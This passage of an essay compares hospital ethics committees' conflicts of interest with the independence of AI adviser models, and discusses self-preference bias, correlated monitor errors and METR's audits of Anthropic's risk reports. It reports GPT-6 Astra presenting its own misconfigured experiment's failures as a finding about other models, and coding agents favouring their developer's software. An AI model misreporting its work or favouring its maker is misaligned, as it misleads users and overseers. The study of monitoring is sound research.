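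- refer it to the hospital's ethics committee
- ask for a consultation from outside

The paper proposes a points system for choosing how to handle a conflict of interest. This is useful because conflicts vary widely in seriousness. A consultant who once worked with the patient's surgeon might only need to mention it, but if she is treating the patient herself, a colleague can take over the consultation.

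But handing the case to a colleague doesn't help when the whole hospital has a conflict of interest. Suppose a patient is in a coma because of a mistake in the operating theatre, and the hospital will probably owe less compensation if he dies soon. Every consultant on the payroll and most members of the committee work for the organisation that would save the money. Of the six responses, only an outside consultation is certain to take the case away from people with that conflict.

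### Four disputes that reached the public

Pope gives four examples of what he regards as corruption. In the first, a Wisconsin woman asked an ethics committee to review her decision to remove the feeding tube from her 71-year-old sister, who had severe dementia. The committee said it would agree only if no relative objected. One did, so the tube stayed in. Pope thinks removing it would probably have been in the patient's interest. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that the committee seemed to see its job as protecting the facility from liability.

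The second patient was Brianna Rideout, a comatose three-year-old at the Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania. The day after her insurance ran out, the ethics committee authorised doctors to withdraw her ventilator over her parents' vehement objections. The hospital denied that cost played any part. But her medical records contained notes that the insurance was running out, and some committee members later could not recall discussing the case.

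In Houston, Kalilah Roberson-Reese suffered serious brain damage after her breathing tube fell out and she went 20 minutes without oxygen. Within days, the hospital began the legal process for ending life support without her family's consent. She had used up her benefits under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and the hospital might have been held responsible for the accident.

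The fourth case concerned Ruben Betancourt, whom a medical error had left in a vegetative state at Trinitas Hospital in New Jersey. The ethics committee found further dialysis inappropriate. By then his treatment had cost nearly $2 million, much of it unpaid, and his family had a malpractice claim that would be worth far less if he died. A judge ordered the hospital to continue the dialysis. The hospital appealed and asked the court to defer to its committee, but the court refused, citing both the expected lawsuit and the unpaid bill.

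These cases show that a committee can go ahead despite a strong conflict of interest. They are weaker evidence that the conflict changed the result. In the last three, the patient had severe brain damage, and doctors with no stake might also have recommended ending treatment. Pope picked the cases to illustrate corruption, and they span about 15 years, while American hospitals now handle tens of thousands of consultations a year. But families who give in without a lawsuit leave no public record, so the number of such cases could be much higher.

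Hospitals also benefit from continuing treatment in some cases and from stopping it in others. Fear of a lawsuit kept the Wisconsin woman on her feeding tube, while an unpaid bill gave Trinitas a reason to stop dialysis. A committee that protected its hospital in every case might therefore recommend continuing treatment about as often as stopping it, so researchers cannot detect capture just by checking whether a committee usually favours ending treatment.

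### The committee with the last word

The Texas Advance Directives Act gives a hospital's ethics committee unusual power. In other states, according to Pope, doctors usually give in when a family demands treatment they consider inappropriate, because the law forbids them to stop or leaves them unsure. Texas offered them a way to end the dispute. Pope describes the original procedure in five stages:

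1. The hospital gives the family at least 48 hours' notice of a committee meeting.
2. The committee reviews the physician's judgment that the treatment is inappropriate.
3. If the committee agrees with the physician, the family receives its decision in writing.
4. The hospital continues the treatment for ten days and tries to transfer the patient to a doctor or hospital willing to provide it.
5. If nobody has accepted the patient, the doctor may stop the treatment on the eleventh day.

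Doctors who followed these steps were safe from lawsuits, criminal charges and professional discipline. The committee was made up largely of the hospital's own people, and its decision in a family's dispute with the hospital was final because the family could not ask a court to review it.

The best-known challenge concerned Tinslee Lewis, an infant at Cook Children's Medical Center whose family opposed the doctors' plan to withdraw life support. *Court Ruling on Life Support Withdrawal Affects Ethics Committees* (2021) reports that a judge ruled in January 2020 that the hospital could end life support, but a Texas appeals court reversed the decision that July. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2021. The case then returned to the trial court, and the hospital had to continue life support in the meantime.

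Pope, who was interviewed for the article, thought that 48 hours might be too short for a family to prepare for the meeting and take a real part in it. Hospitals elsewhere had modelled their policies on the Texas law. Nothing in this account suggests that money influenced the committee, but a committee can reach an honest decision and still give the family no fair chance to answer.

In 2023, Texas extended the ten-day transfer period to 25 days. A Senate committee's version of the bill raised the notice period from 48 hours to seven days and required the hospital to tell the family how the review works, what the hospital's review committee must consider, and whom to contact about a transfer. The House committee's version, *C.S.H.B. No. 3162* (2023), told the review committee to consider the patient's well-being but forbade it to judge the patient's quality of life. According to the Texas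 Legislature's official analysis, the review committee would have to ask, for instance, whether the treatment "will prolong the natural process of dying".

These changes give a family time to find a lawyer or another hospital, and they rule out one contentious reason for stopping treatment. They do much less to prevent capture, because the hospital still reviews the case internally, and the attending physician's colleagues may sit on the committee during the review even though the physician may not.

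### What a high rate of agreement would show

One obvious test of the Texas system is how often committees side with the physician. Pope's 2014 article gives no such figure. In 2006 a witness complained to Texas legislators that committees did not even report whether their decisions were unanimous. The 2023 act should improve reporting. According to the Texas Health and Human Services Commission (2024), a hospital must now send the state a report within 180 days of notifying the family about a review, and the commission must publish information from these reports. Each report gives the number of days between the patient's admission and the notice, and whether the committee met, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 166.054*.

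Reports that committees nearly always agree with the physician would not prove bias, because doctors choose which disputes to bring. Suppose the doctors in a group of hospitals have 200 disputes with families in a year. They settle 180 by talking, by transferring the patient or by giving way, and take only the 20 they feel surest about to a committee. If the doctors are right in 18 of those, a perfectly fair committee will side with them 90 percent of the time, while a committee that approves everything will do so 100 percent of the time. The difference is only two cases a year, which could easily be chance.

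A lower rate would not prove that a committee was independent either. Suppose it sides with the doctors in 15 of the 20 cases, or 75 percent. Its judgment would still not look independent if those 15 included all ten cases where the hospital was losing money on the patient, but only five of the ten where an insurer was paying.

A better test would compare patients with similar prognoses and known wishes but different bills. Researchers could also remove the hospital's name and all financial details from the files and ask outside reviewers to judge the same cases. If the hospital's committee recommended ending treatment more often than the reviewers did, and mainly for patients whose bills nobody was paying, that would be strong evidence of capture.

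### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Pope does not want to abolish hospital committees. He accepts that insiders have substantial advantages because they know the hospital and the treatment team and can easily meet the patient and the family. A consultant who works in the building may know that a certain surgeon always sounds more hopeful than the results justify, which an outsider would have no way of learning from an hour on a video call.

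Insiders may also hear about more cases. *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, a German study, found that teams with a trained ethics consultant among their members used consultation more often and were more satisfied with it. The study also recommends that consultants take a neutral or outsider role, and that members of the treatment team with clinical or administrative responsibility not act as consultants. This recommendation is in tension with the finding, because a consultant who is close to the team is easier to ask for help but has a harder time staying neutral.

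Some clinicians already see little use in their own hospital's ethics committee because it cannot enforce its recommendations, and an outside adviser would have even less influence over them. An outside adviser who depends on the hospital for referrals also sees only the cases the hospital chooses to send, so the hospital can keep an embarrassing case quiet by not referring it.

Some insiders do recognise a conflict of interest. When Rudolfo Torres fell into a coma at the Hennepin County Medical Center in Minnesota, probably because of malpractice there, his doctors wanted to remove his ventilator. Ronald Cranford, who chaired the hospital's ethics committee, declined to review the case because the mistake had happened in his own hospital. He asked the committees of three other hospitals to review it, and the Minnesota Supreme Court found their reports very useful. But the outside review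 depended on Cranford's scruples, and another chair could have kept the case.

A consultant may be able to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. On the ward, she needs permission to read charts, and she needs to spend time with staff and be known to them. She can do this without being employed by the hospital. Pope mentions hospitals that use a part-time ethicist based at a university, and an academic centre in Milwaukee that staffs a consultation service for hospitals in the area. The university pays such a consultant and decides on her promotion, and she can still get to know the ward. But the hospital can always end the contract, so the university may discourage her from upsetting the hospital.

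### Sending cases to a committee outside the hospital

Pope's main remedy is a committee that serves several institutions, so that no hospital controls the judgment of its own dispute. Pope describes four forms:

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Hospital committees share teaching and model policies but keep their own cases | A consortium in the Kansas City area |
| Extramural | A hospital sends its cases to a committee or service elsewhere | Small hospitals that use a larger hospital's committee |
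| Quasi-appellate | A shared panel hears cases that a hospital's own committee could not settle | Three institutions in Fort Wayne, Indiana |
| Joint | Several institutions run one committee in place of their own | Fifteen regional committees for nearly 400 long-term care facilities in New Jersey |

A network helps with training but leaves each hospital in charge of its own disputes. Under the Fort Wayne panel, a hospital gives up some control but still has a say. Each of the three institutions sends three representatives, and a local philosophy professor and a lawyer join them. In a dispute at one hospital, at least eight of the eleven members come from outside it, including people who do not work for any of the three institutions.

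The law professor Susan Wolf objects that health professionals from the participating hospitals would still dominate a shared committee. Doctors from three hospitals may share assumptions about what families should accept, and each hospital may judge the others leniently in the hope of the same treatment. Pope replies that the available data do not suggest that professional loyalty corrupts shared committees, but this reply is weak if hardly anyone has looked for such an effect. He agrees in a footnote that researchers should compare shared committees with ordinary ones to test whether the shared ones perform better.

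The need to keep customers can also bias an outside service toward hospitals. Pope expects extramural committees to do better work partly because they have an incentive to keep the institutions they serve as "customers". But hospitals, not families, choose the service and renew its contract, so a service that often ruled against hospitals might lose business to one that didn't. A state could reduce this problem by assigning cases to committees or by paying for the service out of a common fund.

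Shared committees remain rare outside long-term care. They take time to organise, and some hospitals worry about lawsuits or revealing their problems to competitors. A community committee in Nevada dissolved soon after it formed, largely because of liability concerns. Pope thinks the biggest obstacle is that hospitals have little reason to change, since their own committees satisfy the accreditation rules and serve the hospitals' interests. If he is right, the hospitals with the worst conflicts of interest will be the last to adopt shared committees.

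### Outside members, disclosure and protected posts

A less drastic remedy is to add outsiders to the hospital's own committee. About half the committees in the survey that Hoffmann and Tarzian cite included a community representative. One outsider among a dozen staff members can ask awkward questions, but is easy to outvote and depends on the staff for medical facts.

Some rules go further. Israel requires an independent chair for the ethics committees created by its 1996 patients' rights law. In the United States, most members of a board that reviews research with prisoners must have no association with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. A similar rule for hospitals might require a majority of outsiders on any committee that can end treatment against a family's wishes. Richard Saver, another law professor, doubts that outside members would help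 much, because companies have not performed better after adding independent directors to their boards. But a company's board has a different job, and profits are a poor measure of whether a committee treated a family fairly.

Disclosure takes little effort. At the first meeting, a consultant can tell the family who pays her, whether the hospital has a financial or legal stake in the case, and whether they may reject her advice. That last point alone might have changed what Phebe Mantha's parents did. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. A family that learns of it and has nowhere else to go may just trust the committee less, as the Ludfords did.

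Protecting the consultant's job would address the fear of dismissal more directly. A hospital could appoint its lead consultant for a fixed term of, say, six years and let only an outside panel dismiss her early. This proposal rests on an analogy with judges, who have secure posts so that they can rule against the government that pays them. Job security would not help if the hospital chose someone compliant, and it would make an incompetent consultant harder to remove. It would also do little for the doctors and nurses who serve on committees alongside their main jobs, because their careers depend on other people in the hospital.

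### Appeal to a court

Courts are the reviewers most clearly independent of the hospital, and judges sometimes refuse to follow a committee. A Michigan court gave little weight to a committee that had not talked to the rest of a patient's family before supporting his wife's request to end his life support. A committee that knows a judge may read its reasoning has a motive to hear everyone and write a proper report.

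Judges also make mistakes. In Massachusetts, Haleigh Poutre's stepfather beat her into a coma, and doctors declared that she was in a persistent vegetative state. The state's highest court approved an official request to end her life support. She then improved enough to breathe on her own and follow simple commands. The court's independence could not make up for a wrong prognosis. The legislature responded by requiring a written recommendation from the hospital's ethics committee in such proceedings, which added a check by the people closest to the patient.

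Litigation is also slow and expensive. Courts usually order treatment to continue until they can hold a full hearing, and the patient often dies first. The family then gets the treatment it wanted, but nobody decides who was right, and a patient who would have refused the treatment has to endure it.

Ontario has an intermediate option, the Consent and Capacity Board, which is an independent tribunal that the provincial government created. When a hospital and a family cannot resolve a dispute, the board can make a binding decision, which either side can appeal to the courts. The hospital does not appoint or pay the board's members. A family still needs help to argue its case against doctors and hospital lawyers, so some American ethics committees have offered to pay for the family's lawyer.

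## How independent is an AI adviser of the model it advises and of its developer?

Disputes about hospital ethics committees often fail to distinguish two ways an adviser can lack independence. An adviser has a shared interest if its judgment tends to favour the organisation that provides it. It has a shared error if it makes mistakes on the same cases as the person or model it advises, even though nobody gains. The Massachusetts court that approved ending Haleigh Poutre's life support had no stake in her hospital but accepted her doctors' wrong prognosis. Trinitas Hospital stood to save a great deal of money if Ruben Betancourt died, though its committee may have judged his prognosis correctly.

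The two failures need different remedies. Making an adviser model more capable will not help if its developer has trained it to judge the developer's products leniently. Two models that have learned the same mistaken belief from the same text will share that error even if neither developer profits from it.

### How a developer can shape an adviser

A developer usually writes the standard that its models apply, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec and Anthropic with Claude's constitution. A standard can serve the developer's financial interests without mentioning money. In the earlier example, a daughter wants an agent to message her father in his dead wife's name. A rule that tells the adviser to respect the user's wishes unless doing so could seriously hurt someone favours the daughter, who pays for the agent, over her father. The developer may believe in the rule because it respects people's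 freedom, but the rule also keeps customers happy, and nobody can tell from the text which reason counted for more.

Training can make an adviser depart from even a fair standard. If the scoring program marks down advice that annoys users, the adviser will learn to annoy them less, whatever the published standard requires. Outsiders can read the standard but cannot fully see how the scoring works.

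The developer also chooses the cases used to test the adviser. An adviser can pass hundreds of cases about weapons and fraud without being tested on any in which good advice would cost its developer money, such as a case about whether a lonely teenager should spend less time with the developer's own chatbot.

The power to replace the adviser also affects its independence. I infer from the comparison with hospitals that an AI adviser avoids some of the pressures on hospital consultants, but that choosing an agreeable one is much easier. A model has no salary, promotion or friendships at work to lose, and it doesn't have to face an angry surgeon the next morning. But while a hospital has to guess what a new committee member will recommend, a developer can train ten versions of an adviser, read what each recommends in the same thousand cases, and release the one it likes best. This can happen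 without bad faith, because staff who regard objections to their own product as mistakes will naturally pick a version that objects less often.

A hospital ethics consultant can resign or complain publicly if the hospital pressures her. When a developer changes an adviser model's values, every consultation changes at once, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing.

However, capture is easier to detect in a model than in a hospital ethics service. Hospital researchers would have to find patients with similar prognoses and different bills, then compare the advice given, whereas a developer or an auditor can write one case and change only who stands to gain. Suppose a user has found that a chat service leaks children's messages and asks whether to tell a regulator. If the adviser recommends reporting a rival's service in 85 percent of runs and its own developer's in 60 percent, the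 gap suggests that it favors its developer. The test also needs a model from a third company for comparison, because the two companies might have different privacy records, which any well-informed model might take into account.

### Do models favour the company that built them?

The evidence is mixed and comes from programming. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which researchers told two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, who had written a piece of code. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code attributed to its own company, but both slightly preferred code attributed to a person.

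The researchers then gave each agent 25 realistic tasks in which a program had to call an AI model, for instance to classify or summarise text. Each agent had to choose a software kit for connecting to a model and overwhelmingly chose its own company's, so a user who accepts the code becomes that company's customer.

Neither company necessarily intended this. A developer's agent has probably seen many examples of the developer's own software in training, and may write what is familiar. The result is commercially useful to the developer either way. Only asking the agents to grade each company's work would have missed the bias, because it appeared in a choice that looked purely technical. This suggests testing a values adviser's ordinary recommendations as well as asking it directly what it thinks of its developer. Two models and one kind of software choice are too little evidence to show how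 common such favouritism is, let alone whether it extends to moral advice.

### Preferring its own answers

Researchers have studied self-preference much more thoroughly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked about patients' care, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without seeing which model had written which.

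For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its own model ranked it second, the bias is two places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well doesn't by itself make a model look biased toward its own work.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about half as large when the models judged 200 simulated consultations with patients.

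Simpler measures can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4 percent of comparisons, but this overstates its bias, which was 0.97 places, because the other judges usually put its answer first too. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had warned that comparing a judge's scores for its own and others' answers confuses bias with quality. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A developer that looked only at the scores would conclude that Terra was biased against its own answers. The safest test of an adviser therefore uses the kind of judgment it will actually make, such as choosing between two plans.

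The bias appeared in the main test even though the authors' names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the written marking criteria did not reduce it.

This suggests that self-preference has more to do with shared error than with loyalty. A model that rates long, cautious answers highest will tend to write them, and will then rank its own answers highly. Similarly, a consultant who rereads her own report will find that it covers everything she thought important. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this explanation, because it found stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. But a model might both recognise answers in its most typical style more easily and rate them higher because of that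 style.

Using a sibling model as the adviser probably won't help much. Ansari and colleagues found that judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Each family's two models ranked both of the family's answers, so half of these rankings were of a sibling's answer. If models favoured only their own answers, including the siblings' answers should have cut the average to roughly 0.6. It stayed about the same, which suggests that models favour their siblings' answers almost as much as their own. Ansari and colleagues are more cautious, saying they cannot separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for its family's without more models per family and repeated answers from each. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge descriptions of images, found a preference for the family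 in nine of the 12 scores that Qwen-based models gave one another.

Not every model favors its own answers. *UDA* (2025), a study of earlier models, found that some rated their own answers much lower than other judges did. A developer therefore has to measure self-preference in the adviser it plans to use, and can't correct for it by a fixed amount.

### When people judge the work

Most of these figures compare models with other models, and all the models may be wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer three places higher than the other judges do, but the others might have overlooked the answer's merits.

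The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by grading models against the standard it expects of its own employees. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch's everyday work. None met the standard. In research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that reviews a draft by a copy of itself might likewise approve the draft over a better alternative.

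*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a mistake in an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra reviewing the write-up might well have accepted this explanation, because it would share whatever led the first copy to it. A colleague who had run such experiments would probably have asked about the limit.

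### How many mistakes slip through?

Researchers say two models have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. To see how much this matters, suppose an acting model makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of cases, or 100 in every 1,000. An adviser reviews every case, and the acting model corrects any mistake the adviser points out. Suppose also that the adviser missed 20 percent of mistakes in the developer's tests.

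If the adviser's misses are unrelated to the causes of the acting model's mistakes, it will miss about 20 of the 100 mistakes, and 2 percent of all cases will end badly. But the developer may have tested the adviser on mistakes that people invented or other models made. If the adviser shares the acting model's blind spots, it may miss 80 percent of the mistakes this model makes. Then 8 percent of cases will end badly, only slightly fewer than the 10 percent without an adviser.

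| Adviser | Share of the acting model's mistakes it misses | Mistakes caught per 1,000 cases | Mistakes that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with different blind spots | 20% | 80 | 20 (2%) |
| Good in tests, but with the same blind spots | 80% | 20 | 80 (8%) |
| Mediocre, with different blind spots | 40% | 60 | 40 (4%) |

The last row shows that a mediocre adviser can protect people better than one with excellent test results. If the developer relaxes other checks because it has an adviser, the adviser that shares the model's blind spots could make things worse.

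A developer can directly measure how independent an adviser is of the model it advises. It can collect the acting model's decisions that human reviewers later judged wrong, count how many the adviser catches, and compare that rate with the adviser's rate on other models' mistakes. If the adviser catches 80 percent of the other models' mistakes but only 20 percent of the acting model's, it is a bad match for that model.

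It is hard to agree on what counts as a mistake in a value-laden decision. Reasonable people will disagree about whether the daughter's messages are kind or cruel, but they would probably agree that an agent made a mistake if it read the father's request never to lie to him and ignored it. Reviewers could reasonably start with overlooked wishes, invented facts and people left out of consideration, since they can identify these without first settling the moral question.

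### Agreement is not accuracy

It is easier to measure how often models agree than how often they make the same mistake, but agreement is less informative. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Llama 3 wrote 1,248 multiple-choice questions about medical ethics, based on topics in the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. All three models answered every question, and 12 practising doctors answered a random tenth. The models agreed with one another on 76.8 percent of answers, the doctors agreed with one another on 55.9 percent, and the doctors and models agreed on 57.9 percent.

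Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' consistency might make them useful as consultants in ambiguous cases, but this doesn't follow, because models can agree on wrong answers. Two models that agree on 77 of 100 questions may be right on all 77, or they may be right on 50 and make the same mistakes on the other 27. The comparison with doctors is also uneven, because models wrote the questions and the possible answers.

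Soffer and colleagues also suggest that the doctors may have disagreed because several values were at stake. In questions about teenagers who wanted confidential advice on sexual health, all the models chose strict confidentiality, while some doctors would have made exceptions because of the risk to the patient or others. A hospital that got the same answer from three models might never learn that its own doctors were divided.

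These models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. More recent results from Ansari and colleagues hint that models from different developers often make similar judgments, though on clinical questions rather than ethical ones. Their published figures imply that the seven other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answer first about 65 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if they had chosen at random. Claude Opus 5 may have written the best answers, or the judges may have shared a preference for its style. All the judges also tended to favour longer answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places, even after the researchers adjusted for which model had written it.

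### An adviser or a standard from elsewhere

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. Using an adviser from a different developer removes the most obvious source of shared error, and that developer has no direct reason to protect the acting model's developer. But the two models will have learned from much of the same public text, and their developers may have trained them in similar ways. The acting model's developer therefore still needs to test the adviser on the acting model's mistakes.

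An outside adviser's maker also has its own interests, since it may compete with the acting model's developer or want to keep that developer as a customer. If the developer can try advisers from three companies and keep the one that objects least, it regains most of the influence it gave up, as a hospital does when it picks its own outside ethics service. It would be safer for users or a regulator to choose the adviser. The daughter might also object to an outside adviser because her family's emails would go to two companies.

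Developers could also let others write the standard, as Bai and colleagues suggested for constitutional AI. A group that included carers and people with early dementia might require an adviser to ask what the affected person has said about the matter before it supports deceiving him. The daughter's agent would then have had to mention her father's request.

Having outsiders write the adviser's standard would weaken the developer's influence over what the adviser is supposed to do. But the developer would still train the adviser and decide whether it had followed the standard, so the outsiders would need some way to test that themselves. A new standard also does little to prevent shared errors, because two similar models can misread the same sentence in the same way.

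### What an outside audit can establish

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models. Both shared interest and shared error could weaken such a review. Anthropic also had METR, an outside non-profit that tests advanced AI models, review the report.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. The review shows what outsiders can learn about a developer's claims, though it did not examine an adviser's moral judgment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.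 The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

An outsider can accept a company's conclusion and reject its reasons. This is valuable because a risk that was low only because the models were not capable enough may not stay low with the next model. METR also read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

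Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An ethics consultant who reads only the doctor's summary and never meets the patient has much the same problem.

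Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed only minor points after receiving the company's comments. An unused veto still matters, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

METR later got much more access, and the results show a different limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have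 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the removal. More access gave the auditor a better view, but the public has to take more of its reasoning on trust.

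In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) disputes that METR deserves that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

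METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, though friendship could still have a milder influence. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors. METR is closer to a university ethicist who works in a hospital under a contract that the hospital can end.

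An audit of an adviser model could go further than METR's October review, because the auditor could question the adviser directly. The auditor could write cases the developer has never seen and vary who stands to gain, which would reveal any bias towards the developer. It could also show the adviser real mistakes made by the acting model and count how many it catches. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the developer would have to submit each new version before deploying it.

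## How competent are ethics consultants, and what have standards achieved?

Most ethics consultants in American hospitals have little formal training in ethics, and few hospitals check the quality of their advice. ASBH, the field's professional body, has worked since the 1990s to define what a competent consultant should know and do. Hospitals can now measure their consultants against these standards, but there is little evidence that patients get better advice as a result.

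### Training and evaluation

In their national survey, Fox and colleagues asked how the people who had done consultations in the past year had learned to do them. On average, 8.0 percent had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, 40.3 percent had learned under the direct supervision of an experienced consultant, and 41.3 percent had learned without formal supervision. In 2000, 5 percent had a fellowship or degree, but the increase could be due to chance. Doctors and nurses made up 47 percent of these consultants, while the hospitals described only 2 percent as ethicists.

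A consultant can be good without a degree. A nurse who has spent 20 years with dying patients may talk to a frightened family better than a philosopher. Learning without supervision is a bigger worry, because a consultant who lets the doctors do most of the talking in family meetings may never hear that this is a mistake.

Hospitals have also become less likely to look for such mistakes. The share with a formal process for evaluating their consultation service fell from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 19.1 percent in 2018. The growth in the number of hospitals with active services explains only part of the fall, though new services may take time to set up an evaluation. If both percentages refer to active services, the share of all general hospitals that formally evaluate their consultations also fell, from about 18 to about 14 percent.

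Some of these evaluations were modest. In a quarter of the hospitals that described their evaluations, the consultants or committee members only reviewed and discussed their own past cases. About 14 percent used an ethics expert from outside the service, and 8 percent surveyed people who had taken part in consultations.

### Small hospitals and rare practice

The national averages hide a wide gap between large and small hospitals.

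| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 1–99 beds | 500 beds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Median consultations a year | 1 | 32 |
| Average consultations a year | 1.7 | 74.5 |
| No consultations in the past year | 27.3% | 0% |
| Informant thinks funding is sufficient | 70.6% | 31.7% |

Hospitals with 500 beds or more averaged 1.61 consultants with a fellowship or degree in bioethics. The size groups below 300 beds averaged between 0.40 and 0.68. About half of major teaching hospitals formally evaluated their ethics consultation service, compared with 11 to 22 percent of other hospitals.

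No hospital with fewer than 100 beds reported a formal evaluation, but the survey included only 16 hospitals of that size with an active service. If one in six such hospitals evaluated its service, a sample of 16 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

Consultants at most hospitals get very little practice. The median service handled three cases a year, with about four people working on each and seven taking part over the year. If they shared the work evenly, each would take part in fewer than two cases a year, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians. A consultant at such a hospital who helps with a dispute over a feeding tube may not see another for several years. By then the hospital's policy may have changed, and she will have had few chances to practise calming an angry family.

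With so few cases, a hospital also struggles to tell a good consultant from a poor one. Suppose an expert would approve 80 percent of one consultant's cases and 60 percent of another's. If each handles three cases in a year, the better consultant has a 51 percent chance of having all three approved, and the weaker one has a 22 percent chance. Even careful evaluators would often rank the two wrongly or be unable to rank them.

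According to Fox and colleagues, some services treat a high caseload as a sign of quality. It is a poor sign by itself, because a consultant whom nobody corrects can keep repeating the same mistake.

Small hospitals may also need different skills. Fox (2016), in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*, writes that academics at large teaching hospitals dominate American bioethics and usually write its standards. These academics might assume that every hospital needs someone who can handle the most complex cases, although some hospitals may rarely see one. In the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), Fox describes large and small hospitals as "two completely different worlds". Most informants at the smallest hospitals were content with their funding, perhaps because they needed little or because they did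 not know what a better service could do.

### Same case, different advice

Researchers can also compare the advice that several consultants give on the same case, as Fox and Stocking did in a study published in 1993. Their 154 subjects were attending an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, and the response rate was 77 percent. Most respondents sat on ethics committees, and 62 percent were ethics consultants. They read seven versions of a case about a patient in a persistent vegetative state and chose what to recommend about life-prolonging treatment. The versions differed in what the patient's advance directive said and what the family wanted.

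The respondents broadly agreed on only one of the seven versions. In that version, the advance directive and the family both called for an end to treatment, and 93 percent of respondents recommended stopping all of it. Their answers to the other six varied considerably, and no respondent followed the patient's directive in every version.

Recommendations also depended on the family's wishes, the law, the use of scarce resources, and whether the respondents would want such treatment for themselves. The influence of personal preference is the most troubling result, because a consultant who would hate to live on a feeding tube may press a family to stop feeding a patient who had no such objection. Fox and Stocking could not mark the deviant answers as wrong, because the professional guidelines they examined were mostly too ambiguous to settle the cases.

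Later comparisons are smaller or less direct. *Examining how American and Japanese experts analyze an Alzheimer's case* compares two American and two Japanese consultants. All four tried to build consensus among the people involved, but they differed in their recommendations and in how they assessed the treatments and the person speaking for the patient. With only two consultants from each country, these differences may have had little to do with nationality.

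Nagao, Kadooka and Asai (2014), in *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, compared a consultation team with the people who had asked for its advice. The two groups sometimes judged cases differently when the patient was unable to decide, or might have been. The requesters relied more on practical circumstances, while the team examined more critically whether the claims in the case were true. This suggests that consultants add a perspective the requesters lack, although their judgments may not be better.

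Consultants also draw on different literature. For *On what grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter surveyed 95 ethics consultants and educators about the works they use. Kusterbeck's article on the survey reports that they named 451 references, 315 of which came from only one respondent each. Often this hardly matters, because two textbooks can make the same point about who should decide for an unconscious patient. But the respondents also relied on two medical society statements that define "potentially inappropriate treatment" differently, so two consultants could each cite a respected source and give a family opposite advice about a ventilator.

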